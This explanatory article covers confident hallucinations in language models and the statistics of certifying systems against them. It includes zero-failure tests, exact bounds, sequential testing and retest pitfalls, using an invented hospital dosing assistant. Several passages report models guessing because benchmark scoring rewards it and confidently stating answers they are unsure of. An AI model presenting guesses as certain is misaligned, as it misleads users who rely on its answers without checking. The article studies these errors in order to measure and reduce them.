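# Rare confident errors in AI systems and the statistics of certifying them for high-stakes use

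## What it means to certify a system against rare confident errors

Hospitals and law firms now use AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to give useful answers. The answers are usually right, but occasionally one is false, and it may read exactly like the true ones. Certifying a system against such errors means using graded tests to show that they occur less often than a stated rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers have assessed the reliability of ordinary software for decades. Evaluators of language models still rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions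 with known answers.

In an invented example, a group of hospitals gives its doctors, nurses and pharmacists an AI assistant for drug doses. Someone types in the drug and the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and the assistant replies with a dose. It gives 10 million answers a year, and the hospitals want at most one confident wrong dose in 100,000 answers. Even this target allows up to 100 confident wrong doses a year, about two a week.

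### Why a confident error is worse than a hesitant one

A confident error is a false answer that comes without any sign of doubt, or with a confidence score above the level at which users act on it. Readers take statements without markers of doubt as confident, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), so "give 500 mg" is a confident error if the right dose is 50 mg, even without a word like "certainly".

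When a system returns a score with each answer, researchers use different cut-offs for counting an answer as confident. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the term "dangerous overconfidence" for a wrong and clinically risky answer that scores at least 0.80 on a measure of how consistently the model picks the same option over repeated runs. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) look at answers to which a model assigned a probability of at least 0.90.

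These errors are worse than hesitant ones because the user has no cue to check. If the assistant replies "possibly 500 mg, but look it up", a nurse has a reason to open the drug reference. To isolate the effect of wording, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual speakers hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Participants relied on emphatic openings about 65% of the time and on hedged ones less often. People tend to rely on plain openings, such as "The answer is", even more than on emphatic ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while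 sources, or visible inconsistencies in the explanation, lowered reliance on the wrong ones.

Medical training only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. NEJM Clinician summarizes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors did significantly worse on six fictitious cases than those who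 could consult suggestions without them.

Both experiments included many more errors than a good system makes. Users would probably be less vigilant if errors were rarer, since a long run of correct answers gives them little reason to keep checking, but neither experiment tested that.

### Trials, rates and two kinds of confidence

A trial is one use of the system on a question, after which a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the answer was a failure. The same question can produce different results in different trials. Freyer and colleagues ran JEV, a commercial model that picks one of several listed options and returns a probability for each, three times on 1,273 medical examination questions. It chose the same option all three times on 98% of the questions, but the probability it gave that option stayed the same on only 45%. If answers count as confident at 0.9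 or above, the same answer can therefore count as confident in one run, with a probability of 0.91, but not in the next, with 0.89.

The failure rate is the probability that a randomly drawn use of the system ends in the failure being counted. The draw is from what reliability engineers call the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs the system will meet in real use, with their relative frequencies. Suppose the dosing assistant gives a confident wrong dose once in 1,000 questions about newborns and once in a million questions about everyone else. In a general hospital where newborns account for 0.5% of questions, the overall rate is about 0.6 in 100,000, which meets the target. In a children's hospital where they account for 20%, the same assistant fails about 20 times in 100,000.

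A test counts failures in a sample, so the system's true failure rate can only be estimated. If the count is zero, the true rate could be zero or any of many small values above it. Testers therefore report an upper bound, which is the largest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. The confidence level describes the testing procedure. At 95%, if many teams repeated the whole test with fresh questions, at least 95 in 100 of them would get a bound at or above the true rate.

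Model confidence, unlike statistical confidence, is how sure the system appears, or reports itself to be, about one answer. A result from Freyer and colleagues shows both. JEV's model confidence was high for 877 of its answers: it assigned each a probability of at least 0.90, with a mean of 0.982. Of those answers, 98.29% were correct. The statistical confidence in that figure is expressed by its 95% interval, 97.20% to 98.96%, so an error rate as high as 2.8% among them remains compatible with the test. JEV's probabilities happened to match its record closely. Another model in the same test, Solar Decide, had almost the same mean probability, 0.979, over 1,017 answers, but only 89.18% of those were correct. A high score from a model is not evidence about its failure rate until somebody has compared such scores with graded answers.

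### The four parts of a claim

A certification claim has to state the failure it covers, the conditions of use, an upper limit on the failure rate, and the statistical confidence in that limit. For the dosing assistant, the claim might be that on questions that arise in the ordinary work of these hospitals, it gives a confident wrong dose in fewer than one in 100,000 answers, with 95% statistical confidence. Changing any one part of the claim can change the figures substantially.

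The definition of failure alone can change an error rate more than tenfold. Wind and colleagues had 34 language models answer 200 radiology questions without outside material. On average, 26.5% of the answers were wrong. Of the same answers, 12.0% were options that clinicians had marked in advance as plausibly leading to meaningful harm, 8.0% met the definition of dangerous overconfidence, and 1.8% directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. The hospitals would likewise have to decide whether a dose 3% too high counts as wrong, or only a dose outside the range in their drug reference.

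Conditions of use matter about as much, and a rate measured with one set of supporting documents does not carry over to another. When the same 34 models received a short clinical explanation with each question, dangerous overconfidence fell from 8.0% to 1.6%. When they received passages from a radiology reference site instead, it was 5.7%. The 1.6% is a best case that no hospital could reproduce, because clinicians wrote the explanations with the correct answer in hand.

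Accuracy percentages close to 100 hide large differences in failure rate. Over a million queries, 99.9% accuracy means 1,000 failures and 99.999% means 10. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy on variants of school arithmetic problems, and estimated that their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

The amount of testing a claim requires depends on the statistical confidence demanded. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety in Britain, gives a worked example in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). In that example, a failure means that a protection system doesn't act when the plant needs it, and the tests have to follow the operational profile. Showing a rate of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 failure-free tests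 at 99% confidence, and about 7,000 at 50%. The guide also treats one in 10,000 as the best figure anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, and the dosing target is ten times stricter than that.

That comparison needs care because a reactor's protection system is used far less often than the dosing assistant. If a plant needed its protection system once a year, one failure in 10,000 demands would mean one failure in 10,000 years on average. With the same failure rate per question, the dosing assistant would give 1,000 confident wrong doses every year.

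### Errors per answer and errors per confident answer

A rate is a fraction, and the claim has to say what stands underneath. Suppose that a share *c* of all answers is confident and that a share *e* of those confident answers is wrong. The rate of confident errors per answer is then *c* × *e*. The results of Freyer and colleagues supply real values, with 0.90 as the cut-off for a confident answer:

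| Model | Confident answers (*c*) | Wrong among them | Errors per confident answer (*e*) | Confident errors per answer (*c* × *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 877 of 1,273 (68.9%) | 15 | 1.71% | 1.18% |
| Luna Decisions | 979 of 1,271 (77.0%) | 26 | 2.66% | 2.05% |
| Kev 4B | 199 of 1,273 (15.6%) | 6 | 3.02% | 0.47% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 752 of 1,273 (59.1%) | 96 | 12.77% | 7.54% |

JEV has the lowest error rate among confident answers, but Kev 4B makes fewer than half as many confident errors across all answers because it is seldom confident. Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models of this type in the study, with 67.7% of questions right against JEV's 88.3%.

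For the hospitals, the rate per answer determines how many confident errors occur in a year, and the rate per confident answer is the chance that a confident dose on a doctor's screen is wrong. If 80% of the assistant's answers are confident, a target of one error in 100,000 answers allows one in 80,000 confident answers. If only 20% are confident, it allows one in 20,000. The total is 100 errors a year in both cases, but each confident answer is four times as likely to be wrong in the second. A claim about the rate per answer should therefore include the value of *c*.

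Otherwise a developer could meet the target by attaching a warning to every reply. Confident errors would disappear from the count, and users might well stop reading the warnings. Work by Rathi and colleagues offers some evidence for that worry. Models hedge more in Japanese than in English, and the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues also extend the multiplication to estimate the chance that a person relies on a wrong answer. Among emphatic English answers from GPT-4o, 11.26% were wrong, and people relied on 66.34% of emphatic answers, so the estimated chance is 7.47%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, and because its two factors come from different sets of questions.

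Published "hallucination rates" often use yet another denominator. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave language models 6,000 factual questions and told them to answer only if confident, so a wrong answer on this test is close to a confident error. They divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of the remaining 61%). Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. On the updated test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is 4 wrong answers for every 100 questions the model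 did not get fully right, so it cannot be used as an error rate per answer.

### The size and content of ordinary benchmarks

The usual benchmarks are tiny relative to a target of one in 100,000. Among those that Artificial Analysis lists, GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across many subjects, and HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations. Tests closer to the dosing assistant's work are even smaller. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* covers 91 prescribing-error scenarios, and *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) covers 100 prescriptions with 270 items to assess.

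On a test of 200 questions, one error is a rate of 0.5%, which is 500 times the hospitals' target. Even a test of 5,000 representative questions is too small, because an assistant with ten times the target error rate would have about a 60% chance of completing it without a confident error. Ruling out an error rate that high with reasonable confidence takes tens of thousands of trials, and showing that an assistant meets the target takes hundreds of thousands.

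More questions of the same kind would not be enough either. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample from that population. A hospital needs a third quantity, the failure rate under its own operational profile. Huang and colleagues took their prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese skills competition for pharmacists. Results on those prescriptions support a claim about competition questions, but the dosing assistant would also have to handle misspelt drug names, missing weights and patients whose kidney function changed overnight.

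## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

A language model can produce false statements even if everything in its training text is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue on statistical grounds that errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text. They say the errors survive post-training, when the model is trained further to give useful answers, because the tests developers use to judge models reward guessing.

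"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of co-author Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Errors from pretraining

The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods. Any language model can sort this mixture if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. A model that sorts badly gives some falsehoods about as much probability as truths, so it will also write some of those falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit:

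error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's text scores above the cut-off and how often real text does. Ordinary pretraining keeps it small. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the middle term is about 0.5%. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, the share of its birthday answers that are false is at least 19.5% minus δ.

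The sorting error depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model must have read each one. For facts without a pattern, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong. Many drug doses follow rules, such as milligrams per kilogram, so this result doesn't directly apply to the dosing assistant. But the right adjustment for a rarely used drug in a patient on dialysis may well appear in only one or two documents.

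Errors are still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never err. Such a program does not imitate its training text, so δ is large and the limit allows an error rate of zero.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but most benchmarks do not reward that answer. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine work this way and the tenth gives at most partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

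"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can answer 70 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, the first model gives no answer, while the second guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

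| Threshold *t* | Penalty per wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 70 | −140 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. The guesser scores higher only under the usual scoring, and it makes 24 confident errors if it states its guesses without expressing doubt. The penalty would have to be 99,999 points to discourage stating any dose that is less than 99.999% likely to be right.

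This part of the argument is based on incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under the two scoring rules, so how much of the problem comes from scoring remains open. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show the trade-off in a current model. When asked factual questions from memory, it declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but a benchmark that counted only right answers would rank it higher.

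### How to measure model confidence

Researchers mostly use four measures of model confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The simplest measure is the probability of the answer's first token. If the dosing assistant gives "500" a probability of 0.70 and "50" a probability of 0.25, its model confidence in "500" is 0.70. A second measure is the difference between the two highest token probabilities, which is 0.45 here.

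Semantic entropy, the third measure, compares the meanings of replies. The tester asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups the replies that mean the same thing ("500 mg" and "half a gram"), and calculates how widely the replies spread over the groups. If all the replies fall into one group, the model's confidence is high. The last measure is self-report, in which the tester asks the model how sure it is. Self-report needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, but several studies have found it unreliable.

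A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other score. Solar Decide was badly calibrated on the medical examination questions. Post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

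Good calibration does not make errors rare, since a perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on one in 50 of the answers it scores at 0.98. Calibrated scores can also be useless for finding errors. A model that is right 90% of the time and scores every answer at 0.9 is calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure that ability separately with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 when scores carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

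### Confident errors about facts the model knows

Better training data might be enough to fix confident errors if models made them only where they lacked the facts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also make them where they have the facts. They took trivia and general-knowledge questions and kept those that a model answered correctly on every repeated attempt, which they counted as knowledge. Then they asked the same questions after one of two new introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a hard test, and the text contains spelling mistakes and advice to guess rather than leave a blank.

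The models now got some of the known answers wrong. To decide which of these errors were confident, Simhi and colleagues used the confidence threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above it, depending on the model, the questions and the confidence measure.

The threshold could be low, though. For the base version of Mistral, a small open model, it was a token probability of 0.5, which few hospitals would accept as confident. It is more worrying that the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use, gave a probability of 0.9 or higher to about 20% of its errors on known facts.

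These errors also recurred more often than chance would predict. For Mistral on trivia questions, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. A majority vote over repeated answers can fail to remove errors that recur like this.

Few people introduce a question with a story about two students and a test, so *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used 56 ordinary requests, such as an instruction to be concise and factually accurate, which human raters judged to be neutral. With a subset of these requests, three small models still got wrong between 3.7% and 10.6% of the questions whose answers they knew. Across all the requests and six models, 9% to 43% of such errors were confident. For Mistral, multiplying the two shares gives a confident error on roughly 0.9% of the trivia questions it knew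 and 3.6% of the general-knowledge questions. When another prompt asked Meta's Llama to be truthful and meticulously accurate, the model changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the arctic fox.

Whether the models really "knew" these facts is open to dispute, so Simhi and colleagues tested this in the same study by shifting the models' internal activity in a direction associated with true answers, which adds no new facts. On trivia questions, the shift corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This difference supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

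### What newer models get wrong

The models in those two studies dated from 2024 and were small, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested larger, newer models without web search. Each of their 2,925 questions gives a description that fits two similar scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. One description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until the last sentence, which says that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Hu and colleagues also asked the models separately whether the deciding fact was true of each scientist.

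The table shows each model at its higher reasoning setting, plus DeepSeek without reasoning. The last two columns show each model's average self-reported confidence, out of 100.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when it knew both facts | Wrong when it knew one | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 99.2 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 27.7% | 88.1 | 74.2 |
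| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 36.7% | 91.1 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 84.9 | 84.9 |

Missing knowledge clearly matters, since error rates rose when a model got one of the separate questions wrong. But across the settings tested, between 36% and 80% of the errors occurred when the model had answered both correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because the separate questions had only two possible answers. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles into the question, there were no errors in six of the eight settings.

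Hu and colleagues propose that these errors occur when a strong association overrides a detail that should decide the answer. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The dosing assistant could fail in the same way by recommending a drug's usual dose for a patient with kidney failure, even if it can correctly state that kidney failure lowers the dose. Hu and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they have shown the pattern of errors but not its cause. They designed the questions as traps, so the error rates are not estimates for everyday use. They also had help from Gemini in building the questions, so the ranking may favour Gemini.

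Models have improved since. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) gives internal OpenAI figures in which GPT-6.1 Terra cut the rate of factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Google model's rate was the lowest on AA-Omniscience v1.1 in early November among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

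Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but Gemini models have the lowest hallucination rates on the same test. Models also still make mistakes on easy questions. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time, and Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score is 92.4%. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

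### How far declining to answer can help

Model confidence is still informative on average. In seven of the eight settings that Hu and colleagues tested, self-reported confidence was 6 to 21 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, models were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones on every measure, and 60% to 90% of the errors on known facts fell below the best confidence threshold. A system that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold will therefore avoid many errors.

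A system that answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold cannot avoid errors that score as high as right answers. Suppose a dosing assistant answers 100,000 test questions with no threshold and gets 1,000 wrong, and 200 of those wrong answers score 0.99 or above.

| Declines below | Questions answered | Wrong, score under 0.99 | Wrong, score 0.99 or above | Wrong per 100,000 answers given |
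|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 95,000 | 300 | 200 | 526 |
| 0.80 | 90,000 | 80 | 200 | 311 |
| 0.95 | 80,000 | 5 | 200 | 256 |
| 0.99 | 70,000 | 0 | 200 | 286 |

The first thresholds work well. At 0.80, the assistant makes 72% fewer errors and still answers 90% of the questions (its answer rate). Higher thresholds have few hesitant errors left to remove. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removes five errors and 9,995 right answers, so the error rate among the remaining answers rises. The 200 confident errors remain at every threshold, and they are 200 times the hospitals' target of one in 100,000.

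If a share *h* of the errors scores above the threshold, declining everything below it cuts the number of errors by a factor of 1/*h*. With the 10% to 40% that Simhi and colleagues found, that factor would be 2.5 to 10. The dosing assistant needs a factor of 1,000, so no more than one error in 1,000 could score above the threshold. A stricter threshold helps only if right answers score higher than these errors. Methods that choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee use the same scores, so they cannot distinguish these errors from right answers either.

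Evidence from outside the model can lower this floor. When Hu and colleagues tried to detect a small Llama model's errors on their scientist questions, detectors based on the model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.58, hardly better than chance. A program that compared the answers with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.987. This was a much easier task because the profiles contained the deciding facts. But a hospital that checks each dose against its drug reference would have a similar advantage wherever the reference covers the case.

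## How many trials it takes to bound a rare error rate

A hospital can make confident errors rarer by checking doses against its drug reference, but it needs graded trials to show how rare they are. The simplest design is a zero-failure test, which a system passes only if it completes a preset number of trials without a failure. For the hospitals' target of one confident wrong dose in 100,000 answers, that number is about 300,000. Some common practices, such as retesting after a failure or asking the same question many times, make the test much weaker evidence than it seems.

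### The zero-failure test

Suppose the assistant fails each trial independently with probability *p*. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 trials without failing, so a clean result there is weak evidence that the failure rate is any lower. Its chance of getting through 300,000 is only 5%.

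Testers choose *n* so that a system exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*, where *C* is the statistical confidence they want. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. At 95% confidence, *n* is about 3/*p*, so *n* error-free trials give an upper bound of about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety staff use the rule, as regulators require, to bound the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial.

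| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 95% | Clean trials at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Making the target error rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

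For some systems, running this many trials is impractical. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the formula to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. It would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, 12.5 years to cover that distance.

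The dosing assistant gives 300,000 answers in 11 days, but grading them would take a pharmacist 10,000 hours at two minutes per answer. The formula also assumes that the pharmacist never makes a mistake and that the questions follow the operational profile.

### Allowing for some failures

A system that fails once in 300,000 trials has not met the standard of the zero-failure test, but it may still meet the target. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, covers this case. If testers see *k* failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 1 − *C*. For one failure, that means solving

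(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − *C*

The first term is the probability of no failures and the second is the probability of exactly one. At 95% confidence and for small *p*, a test that allows one failure needs *n* ≈ 4.74/*p* trials, and a test that allows two needs *n* ≈ 6.30/*p*. The dosing assistant would need about 474,000 trials with one failure allowed, or 630,000 with two.

The same pattern holds for looser targets. Showing with 90% confidence that a simulated walking robot fails in at most 5% of runs takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two, according to *CORE-RL* (2026).

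*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that bounds of this kind hold for every number of trials and every true rate. The bounds are slightly conservative because failure counts are whole numbers, so testers usually cannot match the chosen confidence level exactly.

Most published error bars for language models use a normal approximation, which extends the bar 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) on either side of the observed rate *r*. If there are no failures, *r* and the width of the error bar are both zero, which would mean that even ten trials without a failure prove a system perfect. The approximation is also poor when there are only a few failures. With one failure in 474,000 trials, the corresponding one-sided bound is 0.56 in 100,000, while the exact bound is 1 in 100,000.

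Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They consider the approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For rare errors, however, the number of failures matters more than the number of questions. Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures. An assistant with an error rate at the hospitals' limit would need over 3 million trials to produce that many.

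Bowyer and colleagues prefer another approximation, the Wilson interval, because the exact bound is wider than necessary on average. This makes sense for comparing models, but less so for certifying them. With the one-sided Wilson bound, about 271,000 trials without an error would be enough to meet the dosing target, and an assistant with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass 6.7% of the time instead of 5%.

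### The risk that a good system fails

Statistical confidence protects the hospitals from a bad system, but a developer with a good system can still fail the test through bad luck. An assistant that gives one confident wrong dose in a million answers has an error rate ten times lower than the target, yet it has only about a 74% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its error rate must be about 28 times lower than the target.

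A test's power is the probability that a system of a given quality passes it. Allowing more failures raises the power but requires more trials. The table shows tests that bound the error rate at one in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if twice as good as the target | Chance of passing if ten times as good | Times better than the target for a 90% chance |
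|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% | 28 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% | 8.9 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1,050,000 | 57% | 99.9% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1,700,000 | 77% | over 99.9% | 2.4 |

A developer who expects to beat the target by a factor of ten should probably pay for the second or third test. The zero-failure test makes sense if the system is far better than it needs to be, or if trials are very expensive.

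Showing that a system is slightly better than its target takes a very large number of trials. Kalra and Paddock considered driverless cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. After 5 billion miles, a test at 95% confidence would have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, 41 times the distance in the zero-failure calculation. By the same formula, a dosing assistant 20% better than its target would need about 12 million trials, more than the number of questions it answers in a year.

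Estimating a failure rate precisely takes far more trials than showing it is below a limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about 10 million trials. The hospitals would need that precision to rank two good assistants, but not to approve the assistant.

### Stopping a test early

In the tests so far, the developer fixes the number of trials before starting. Suppose instead that the developer plans a zero-failure test, sees one failure, and extends the test to 474,000 trials, the size required when one failure is allowed. After a second failure, the developer extends it again to 630,000. Each of these tests would be valid if chosen beforehand. But the extensions give an assistant whose error rate is exactly at the limit three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 9.4%. If the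 developer could keep extending the test indefinitely, the assistant would eventually pass.

In a sequential test, the tester updates the evidence after each trial and stops when it crosses a threshold. The test is designed to account for these stopping decisions. Wald developed the method for quality control, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies sequential stopping to language models.

For the dosing assistant, the tester could keep a score that compares a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a rate of one in a million. The score starts at 1. A clean trial is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so the tester multiplies the score by 1.000009. A failure is ten times more likely at the higher rate, so the tester divides the score by 10. The assistant passes when its score reaches 20.

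Without failures, the score reaches the passing threshold of 20 after about 333,000 trials, and each failure adds about 256,000 trials. The tester can check the score at any time. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the general result that allows this: if a system does not meet the standard, the probability that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Here α is 5%, so an assistant with an error rate at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

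An assistant whose error rate is a tenth of the target would need about 447,000 trials on average, and it would always pass eventually. The fixed test with two failures allowed takes 630,000 trials and passes the same assistant 97% of the time. Other sequential tests couldn't reduce the average much further. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a formula for the lowest average any sequential test can reach, which is about 396,000 trials for this assistant with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake.

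The choice of sequential method matters much more. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound that also remains valid whenever the tester stops, but its width does not shrink when failures are rare. The assistant would need about 36 billion trials without a failure under that bound. The bound suits failure rates of several per cent, where it needs only thousands of trials.

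Sequential tests still assume that the questions come from a well-defined population in random order and that the system doesn't change during the test.

### Retesting and choosing a winner

A developer whose assistant fails may ask for another test with fresh questions. If the hospitals agree and ignore the first result, an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 9.75% chance of passing at least one of the two tests. With ten attempts, the chance is 40%. Retesting mainly helps borderline systems pass. An assistant with twice the permitted failure rate would pass at least one of ten tests only 2.5% of the time.

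The hospitals can allow for retests by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and dividing the 5% among them. With two attempts, each must reach 97.5% confidence, which takes about 369,000 clean trials. Changing the assistant between attempts does not reset the count. If a developer submits ten versions exactly at the limit and each is tested at 95% confidence, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the old questions is worse, because a developer who has seen the failures can correct those answers without improving any others.

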